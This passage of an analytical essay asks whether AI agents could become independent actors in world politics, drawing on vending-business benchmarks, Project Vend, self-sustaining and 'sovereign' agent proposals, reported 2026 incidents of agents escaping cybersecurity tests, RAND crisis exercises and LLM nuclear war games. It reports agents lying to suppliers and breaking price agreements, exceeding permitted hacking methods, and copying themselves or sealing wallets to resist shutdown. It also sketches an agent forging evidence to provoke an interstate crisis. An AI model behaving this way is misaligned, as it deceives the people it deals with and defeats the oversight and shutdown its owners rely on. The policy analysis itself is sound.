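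The second version is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to exploit the agent, and the score is the average of five runs, each simulating a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It finds products on the internet, negotiates by email and has no user to consult.

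Agents now do well at running simulated vending businesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about $8,018, according to LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2*. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The two results come from different set-ups, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of progress.

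In a vending machine simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5, which won, agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, broke 11 agreements in all and lied to its suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

These agents pass the weak version of the first test of independence, because nobody approved their decisions. They also responded to their rivals' actions, which an entity must be able to do before a state can bargain with it. But their aim came from Andon Labs, whose instructions stressed profit. A government negotiating with such an agent would also have little reason to trust its promises.

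AI companies charge for running an agent by the token, which here means a fragment of text rather than a DAO's token. Under the instructions in Vending-Bench 2, output costs $100 per million tokens, and a run produces 60 to 100 million. A year of management therefore costs $6,000 to $10,000, which is close to the best final balances. The price of computing may matter as much as the agent's skill.

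### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the experiment with real goods, having a version of Claude that staff named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) says they did so because AI will be of limited economic use unless it can work for days or weeks without human intervention. According to the report, Claudius lost money in the first phase. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

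The second phase went better. Anthropic used stronger models and gave Claudius software for tracking customers. AllMind AI's *Project Vend* describes two further agents, a chief executive named Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker named Clothius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that the business expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The sums were still modest, with one progress note showing $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that legal problems and manipulation by customers continued.

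It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agent, because Anthropic's staff kept changing the set-up and the company thinks those changes helped. Anthropic also supplied the model and the original premises. An agent on its own would have had to find a landlord, and nobody would have redesigned its business when it did badly.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafés by June 2026. A café needs a lease and usually a licence to serve food, so its owner has to be a person or a company with legal personality. That owner can replace the AI, however well it manages the café.

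A smaller experiment shows the same dependence. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded goods on behalf of their humans. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a present to itself, explaining that its human had said it could buy one thing for under $5.

### What an agent would need to support itself

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what it would take for an agent to do without such a human. Their definition has four parts. The agent works without real-time oversight, obtains and spends enough resources to keep itself running, can move or copy itself between computers, and changes its methods when conditions change. They arrange these abilities in four levels:

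| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools, at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2 | Hold money and earn at least what it costs to run | The company that hosts it shuts down its machine |
| 3 | Pay for copies of itself on other machines | People close copies faster than new ones appear |
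| 4 | Rewrite its strategies, tools and code as well | As at level 3, but it adapts to each countermeasure |

Claudius was at level 1, even in its profitable weeks, because Anthropic could end the experiment at any time. An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue covers the cost of the model, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. This is the same condition as the second of the four tests of independence.

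The evidence that agents can reach level 2 is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a cheap model from the company MiniMax that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running an agent continuously at that rate would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 before other expenses. The two figures come from different systems, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale. In a 2025 test of complete freelance projects, such as architectural designs, a leading agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, though models have improved a great deal since.

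On long jobs, an agent also builds on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that rewrites its own methods may lose abilities it had before. Qu and colleagues concede that these difficulties explain why no fully self-sustaining agent exists yet. But they argue that an agent need not be good at everything, because one narrow line of work could cover its running costs, and those costs are falling.

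Some AI agents are already partly independent. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites research that observed some of them surviving and others dying out under market pressure. Special hardware can let such an agent create and seal its own keys, so that even the person who launched it cannot take its money. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) emphasise that such an agent can resist human control because of the infrastructure it runs on, without being clever or rebellious.

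Most of these agents are funded by "meme coins", novelty currencies whose value depends on people's attention. This income is fragile and closer to patronage than to trade. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) offers slightly more support for the idea that agents could fund themselves by trading. In its simulation, agents needed energy to keep operating, and they began to produce and exchange resources without explicit economic instructions. However, the researchers had built a world in which production was possible and rewarded, so the result provides little evidence about whether real customers would pay.

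### Persistent and sovereign agents

In autumn 2026, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers addressed the subject in *Sovereign Agents*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) summarises their concern as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

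*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) gives a fuller summary. The report distinguishes two kinds of agent that operate outside human control. A "persistent" agent has a fixed goal that it could finish, while a "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Minimal sovereignty requires the ability to keep itself hosted and change its own directives. An agent would have expanded sovereignty if it could also acquire resources, increase its numbers, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. Hayum and colleagues write, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

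Hermes, an AI agent that maintains a blog from a server in someone's house, scored itself against the list. It failed on hosting because a man named Steve pays the electricity bill. It judged that it had changed its directives, since it had edited its own job description that week to make itself less lazy. The example shows how an agent might rewrite its instructions while remaining entirely dependent on its owner.

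The two accounts disagree about whether an agent must be able to change its goals. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that keep the objective their developer chose, such as steady revenue, and change only their methods. The CNAS definition requires an agent to be able to change its directives as well. An agent that kept earning money as instructed for thirty years after its developer died would be self-sustaining for Qu and colleagues but would not meet the CNAS standard. It would also fall short of Erskine's standard for a moral agent, although that might not matter to a government trying to shut it down.

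### How quickly copies could multiply

At level 3, an agent can lose any one machine and keep running on others. For it to survive, according to Qu and colleagues, new copies must appear faster than people shut down old ones. Some invented numbers illustrate how much small differences between these two rates matter.

Suppose each copy earns $5 a day and costs $4 to run, and a new copy costs $20 to set up. A thousand copies then have $1,000 left over each day, enough for 50 more, so their number can grow by 5 per cent a day. If hosting companies and the police close 4 per cent of the copies daily, the number rises by 1 per cent. If they close 6 per cent, it falls by 1 per cent. Over a year these rates lead to very different populations:

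| Each copy earns per day | New copies per day | Closed per day | 1,000 copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 5% | None | 54 billion |
| $5.00 | 5% | 4% | About 37,800 |
| $5.00 | 5% | 6% | About 26 |
| $4.80 | 4% | 4% | 1,000 |
| $4.40 | 2% | 4% | Fewer than 1 |

The population could not reach the 54 billion copies in the first row, because it would run out of computers and customers long before the end of the year. In the last two rows, a drop of 20 cents in daily earnings stops the growth and a drop of 60 cents wipes out the population, even though the authorities work no harder than before. Anything that makes the work less profitable, such as a fee for opening an account, therefore helps to contain the agents.

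The table also applies only if the copies share their money. If each copy has a separate wallet, and its savings are lost when someone closes that copy, a new copy must survive 20 days before it can afford a successor. At a closing rate of 4 per cent a day, only about 44 per cent of copies last that long, so each copy produces about 0.8 successors on average and the population dies out. To make the population die out, the authorities would need to close only about 3.5 per cent of copies a day, compared with just over 5 per cent when the copies share their money.

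A shared wallet makes the population of copies hardier but also creates a single point of attack. Qu and colleagues note that a developer with access to the wallet could withdraw the funds and stop the copies from reproducing. They expect developers to prefer shared wallets at first, or a tax on each copy's surplus, because both would earn the developers money. The earliest agents may therefore still have a human who profits from them and whom the police could look for.

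### What would limit the growth

Demand is the most obvious limit on the number of copies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that customers will spend $1 million a day on the work these agents can do. That supports 200,000 copies earning $5 a day each. Any further copies would have to share the same money, and at about 208,000 each would earn only $4.80. With 4 per cent of copies closing daily, growth would stop there. Starting from 1,000 copies, the population would take about a year and a half to reach that size, and faster copying could not make it any larger.

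In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, Dean Ball likewise expects competition to push the pay for online odd jobs down to subsistence. Agents with owners would compete for the same jobs without having to spend anything on evading shutdown.

Crime might earn an agent more than lawful work. Ball thinks many self-sustaining agents will turn to it, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent set up for lawful work could drift into fraud if fraud earned more. An agent that broke into computers instead of renting them would also avoid the $4 running cost. But crime gives banks and police a stronger reason to shut down copies, so it might raise both earnings and the shutdown rate, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

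Ball therefore opposes a complete ban, because he thinks it would push agents that could have earned money legally into crime. He proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, so that sellers could refuse to deal with criminal agents and authorities could freeze their assets. The scheme would probably raise the closing rate more for criminal agents than for others. It would also go some way towards recognising lawful agents as economic participants, which may be a larger concession than Ball's critics want to make.

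Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments could not entirely prevent such agents, because central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is probably right, since someone somewhere will be willing to host them. But the agents' effect on the balance of power depends mostly on how many there are, and a few hundred that support themselves by writing advertisements would have little effect.

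### When a state would notice

The hypothetical population of 208,000 copies would take in $365 million a year, less than a fifth of what Médecins Sans Frontières spends. Nearly all of that would go on running costs and replacing copies that are shut down. Income on this scale might interest a tax office, but it would give a foreign ministry no obvious reason to take notice. To match the charity's budget of nearly $2 billion, the agents would need about 1.1 million copies, each earning $5 a day, and enough customers willing to pay for them all.

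States can notice much smaller groups if they do damage. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, had about 600,000 devices at its peak in 2016. An attack using part of it made large websites unreachable across much of the United States, and the FBI tracked down the three men who had built it. Starting in late 2008, the Conficker worm infected millions of computers, including some in the French navy. Companies and governments formed a working group to contain it, and the CNAS report takes that group as a model for dealing with sovereign agents.

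Both programs forced authorities to respond, but neither could bargain, so neither became an actor in world politics. A population of AI agents might be able to bargain if its copies could act together. A thousand copies that each made separate deals would be hard to bargain with for the same reason as Anonymous.

What AI agents have access to can also matter more than how many of them there are. One agent inside the control system of a national power grid would get a president's attention sooner than a million agents selling blog posts.

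### The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests (CNAS, 2026). Some attacked real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The agents in these cases were doing tasks that people had set. The companies wanted to know how well the agents could hack, and the agents used methods far beyond those permitted. In the OpenAI case, Ball writes, they acted without any human's knowledge or approval. This goes beyond what the weak version of the first test requires, because the owner had not chosen to let the agents make these decisions, though the agents still had not chosen the purpose of their tasks.

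OpenAI paid for the computing. The agents could not run without their weights, the numbers that make up a model, and these stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents therefore failed the second test completely. As Ball points out, somebody could have unplugged the computers as a last resort.

The agents also did not try to keep running after the test by copying their weights or looking for other computers. This is weak evidence against the idea that any capable agent with a goal will try to secure its own future, because a short task gives an agent little reason to do so. An agent with a task lasting years might behave differently. Ball thinks that frontier systems may already have the abilities that self-sustaining agents need.

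The agents also failed the hard version of the first test, because OpenAI could stop them once it knew there was a problem. But they went unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The invented population would grow by only about a fifth in that period, but an agent might need much less time to put a single copy of itself on someone else's computer.

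### Is rogue AI already here?

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, holds that rogue AI is already here. Oliver Sourbut agrees, writing in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that "the rogue AI agents are here" and that insiders had warned of this for years. On this view, the decisive fact is that capable systems did serious things that their owners had forbidden and did not notice. Whether an AI was still working on an assigned task makes no difference to the victim of its attack.

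Critics reply that an agent which overreaches on an assigned task has not become independent. An employee who burgles a competitor's office to win a contract has gone rogue, but is still trying to win the contract for their employer. Ball makes the same distinction, calling the OpenAI agents rogue but not sovereign. Sourbut's classification is compatible with it. It has four types of rogue activity: breaking into systems, breaking out of containment, full escape and infiltration by an insider. Only the first two have happened so far.

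Others treat the incidents mainly as failures of security. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta 2026) finds deep flaws in the laboratories' cybersecurity and in the regulation of AI. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson 2026) think that familiar security controls and policy choices can largely contain the threat. If so, the agents were free in 2026 because security was weak, and better security would end that freedom. But the agents are improving too, and four leading companies had all failed to contain them despite strong reasons to avoid embarrassment.

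Much of the disagreement is about the word "rogue", which Krueger applies to an AI that disobeys its owner and the critics to one that has no owner. Krueger's meaning is more useful for judging danger, since a disobedient agent can do great harm during a single task, but the critics' meaning is more useful for judging whether a new power has appeared. After the attack on Hugging Face, everybody knew which company to question, and that company could stop the agents. A state facing an independent AI would have no such company to turn to.

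The public also knows about these cases largely because companies disclosed them. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, warns that developers of frontier systems keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. The public record might not include an agent that had left its owner's computers, or an incident that an owner chose not to disclose.

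The first AI agent without an owner may not have to escape from anyone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers agents that keep running unsupervised after the people they work for die. An agent with a sealed wallet and a small income could continue operating. Ball has also met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release self-sustaining agents on purpose, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation cannot be dangerous. Better containment at a laboratory will not stop someone from releasing an agent deliberately.

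## What crisis exercises and strategic scenarios show

If somebody released such an agent and it damaged another country's power grid, that country's government would have to respond before it knew who or what was responsible. No government has faced this yet, so the closest evidence comes from people and AI models working through invented crises.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

An AI that becomes an independent actor is one of the five security problems on Mitre's list, and RAND built an exercise called Robot Insurgency around it. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

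Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied widely between runs. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

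In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The best responses to China and to a rogue AI were therefore incompatible, since a president could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help.

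Waiting for better information was also dangerous. The players worried about further attacks and said that this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications. These would give the players more time, but they would still have to decide how to treat China.

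Once the players knew about the agents, they wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to understand the AI's aims and communicate with it, but the agents never communicated, so the players had to guess what those aims were. People don't ask about a computer worm's motives, so by asking about the AI's, the players were treating it the way states treat an actor, as something whose choices they had to take into account.

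All four groups thought they would need China's cooperation in the second turn, and that the two governments should set up a back channel for discussing rogue AI before a crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so even a president who decided to trust Beijing might have no reliable way to contact it.

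### What four runs can establish

RAND's designers wrote the independent AI into the scenario, so the exercises provide no evidence that one will appear. The designers also told the players after a week that AI agents were definitely responsible, but a real government might never get such a clear answer.

The sample was small, with fifty people, most of them analysts. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs, and its own staff decided from written notes which issues had mattered most. The biggest limitation is that everybody played for the United States. The exercises therefore show what some Americans would want from Beijing but not whether Beijing would agree. Chinese officials facing similar attacks at home might have suspected Washington.

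RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. Rich Girven writes that the goal of the series "is not prediction but preparedness". Robot Insurgency seems best read that way, because it is better at showing what a government would lack than at forecasting what it would do.

Exercises outside the United States have raised the same question about cooperating with rivals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model to launch a wave of cyberattacks, and no rogue AI was involved. The officials still had to consider whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries.

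In March 2025, a Canadian think tank and the government's Privy Council Office held a workshop in Ottawa whose scenarios included a rogue superintelligence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, recommends that governments, including rival AI powers, cooperate to prevent anyone from building one. RAND's players did not have that option, because the AI in their exercise was already loose.

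### Catalytic war

Robot Insurgency is related to an old worry in nuclear strategy called catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately sets off a war between two states. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence, autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, the main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened.

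James Johnson (2021) acknowledges in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many people considered it unworkable for a third party to provoke a nuclear war between two states. Johnson argues that this has become more plausible because a third party can now manipulate what leaders believe without having a nuclear weapon. It might even attack both states at once and convince each that the other was responsible.

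A small incident from 2016 gives some support to both views. A website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a veiled nuclear threat, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry denied the report, and the exchange went no further.

A third party can also mislead a government without meaning to. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators found within weeks that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

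In nearly all of the literature on catalytic nuclear war, the third party is human. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) argues that it could be a self-sustaining AI agent. The agent could forge evidence, impersonate an analyst whom journalists and intelligence agencies trust, or pay people to cause violence along a disputed border. In this scenario, it does not take control of missiles and might never access a nuclear system.

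### A crisis over computing power

One of Panda's scenarios gives the agent a motive of its own. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are competing to regulate advanced AI and the computers it needs, and their rules begin to threaten the machines that the agent relies on. A crisis between A and B might then be useful to it. Each step depends on an assumption:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| An agent with no owner runs on computers that it pays for | Self-sustaining agents exist, for which the evidence is still thin |
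| New rules in A and B threaten those computers | The agent cannot simply move to a country with looser rules |
| The agent decides that a crisis would help it | It understands politics well enough to plan this, and its training has not made it unwilling to risk a war |
| It causes an incident that looks like B's work | Investigators do not quickly see through the deception |
| A blames B and responds | A's leaders feel unable to wait, and B cannot reassure them |
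| A and B drop or delay the rules | The crisis distracts them from controlling computers, and it ends before a war destroys the computers |

The last assumption seems the weakest. Governments usually tighten their control of important resources in a crisis, so A and B might take over data centres for military use and shut the agent out. A nuclear war would be worse for the agent, because it would also lose power stations and chip factories. Unlike a chemical catalyst, the agent would probably be changed by the process. A capable agent should foresee this, though it might misjudge how far a crisis would go, as human leaders have.

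The number of assumptions also matters. If each of the six had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold less than 2 per cent of the time. If each had a four in five chance, the figure would be 26 per cent. But the assumptions are not independent, because a very capable agent would make several of them more likely at once.

Another of Panda's scenarios requires much less. State A finds an agent in its systems during a crisis, cannot prove who controls it, and assumes out of fear that State B does. The agent might have broken in only to steal computing power, without planning a war. The containment failures of 2026 suggest that agents can get into systems nobody sent them to. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, but if they had attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had little reason to believe it was an accident.

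Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also doubt that intent is necessary. They worry that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information, even if no human or machine wanted a war.

### AI models as national leaders

In another kind of experiment, language models play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now long out of date, in war games between invented countries. All five escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

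In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two sides led fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, each side announced what it would do and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

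At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because a model chose it and twice because a random accident built into the simulation escalated a lesser choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. Nuclear threats and attacks did little to deter opponents, who reduced their level of force afterwards only 25 per cent of the time.

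GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, because it used nuclear weapons far more readily when the alternative was certain defeat. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem safely restrained.

The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. It tested eight models with multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The share of answers that chose nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 per cent across models.

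The two figures differ partly because Payne's is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would contain at least one.

Differences in set-up probably explain the rest of the gap. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain it. Payne's players faced opponents that retaliated, in games with winners and losers, while Jensen and colleagues asked one question at a time. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial".

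The models' answers also change when they arguably should not. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, they sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

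*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied only the language of the prompt and found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results from four crisis simulations and found that the models chose much as people did at first and then diverged. Unlike the models in Payne's study, these explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) ran its own game between two nuclear-armed rivals and concluded that we don't know where the escalation comes from.

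### Playing a state and acting alone

How a model plays a state in a crisis game is weak evidence of how an AI would act for itself. The researchers tell the model which country it leads and what is at stake, and they could have it lead the enemy instead. When GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in a game to avoid defeat, it was protecting the country the researchers had given it, not anything of its own. A self-sustaining agent would have no territory or population to defend. It would need computers, money and a way to avoid being shut down, but these games put none of those at risk.

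The models were also trained on a lot of Cold War strategy, so they may be repeating what people wrote about such crises. They may also detect that the crisis is a game. Several of the nine models Touchent tested refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when Touchent presented the strike as a move in an academic game. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests a similar problem.

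Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that language models are especially unreliable in open-ended war games where they also act as referees. The model then generates both a player's actions and their results, so a dramatic outcome may come from the referee's storytelling as much as from the player's strategy.

These experiments are more informative about governments that take advice from AI than about AI acting independently, so they bear mainly on the claim that AI shifts power between states. They also provide a little evidence about AI's ability to deceive. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, which its opponent had not predicted. An agent would need that sort of skill to deceive two governments, but it would face intelligence agencies rather than another language model.

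A closer test would add a third player, an agent whose computers A and B are about to regulate. Human teams could play A and B without knowing that a model was playing the agent. Researchers could then see whether the model tried to set the teams against each other, and whether the teams noticed.

### How confusion could change relations between states

In RAND's exercises, Panda's scenarios and Payne's games, a government sees a hostile act and has to work out who did it and why. Payne built this problem into the simulation through random accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of games. An accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model received notice of the accident, so its opponent had no information about whether the attack was deliberate.

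An artificial actor that confused attribution could therefore change how two states treat each other well before it rivalled either of them in strength. It would need neither an army nor legal status, and perhaps not much money. A calculation with invented numbers shows how small a push might be enough. Suppose that the United States has suffered an attack, that either China or a rogue AI is responsible, and that the government must choose between confronting China and cooperating with it. The table gives the harm to the United States in each case, on an arbitrary scale:

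| Choice | If China did it | If a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 60 | 30 |

If the government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China did it, the expected harm is 52 from confronting China and 48 from cooperating, so it should cooperate. At 70 per cent, the figures are 44 and 51, so it should confront. A forged clue that moved the estimate by ten points would reverse the decision. In the 60 per cent case, finding out whether China did it before choosing would cut the expected harm from 48 to 24, which supports the RAND players' wish for faster attribution.

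Leaders would probably also begin by thinking it unlikely that a rogue AI was responsible. Suppose they put the chance at 5 per cent and then found evidence ten times as likely to appear after an attack by a rogue AI as after one by China. The chance of a rogue AI would rise only to about 34 per cent, and confronting China would still look slightly better, so good evidence would not be enough to prevent the mistake.

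Real governments have more than two choices, and they have endured many cyberattacks without going to war. In 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Security researchers exposed the forgery within weeks, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. The danger is greater when people have died and leaders fear more attacks in the coming days, as in the first turn of RAND's exercise.

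This kind of influence does not fit the fourth test of independence well. While the deception lasted, A and B would reckon with each other but not with the agent, because they would not know it existed. The agent could affect world politics but could not openly bargain. If A and B discovered it, it might be able to bargain, but it would no longer benefit from their confusion.

None of these exercises involves a DAO. A DAO that paid people to cause trouble abroad could raise the same doubts about who was behind the trouble, though investigators could at least see its payments on the blockchain.

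### When a shared threat brings rivals together

A rogue AI might instead improve relations between rivals, because it would threaten them both. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race to AGI and concludes that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. RAND's players turned to China in the second round for much the same reason. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

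Smallpox was an easier case because neither side blamed the other for it. Governments argued about the origin of COVID-19, and that shared threat made some relations worse. After Australia called for an inquiry in April 2020, China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine, officially because of unfair pricing. A rogue AI would probably be more like COVID-19, because it might well run on a model that an American or Chinese company had built.

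Cooperation would also require each side to reveal weaknesses. China would need to know how the agents had entered American networks to help contain them, and the United States would have to trust China not to use the same route later. One country might also prefer to wait if the agents were doing more damage to the other.

Timing would matter too. RAND's players learned after a week that an AI was responsible. If they had spent that week mobilising around Taiwan, China would have had little reason to believe them when they blamed an AI. The back channel they wanted would therefore be most useful before anyone knew who was responsible, when the two governments could still compare evidence and neither had moved its forces.
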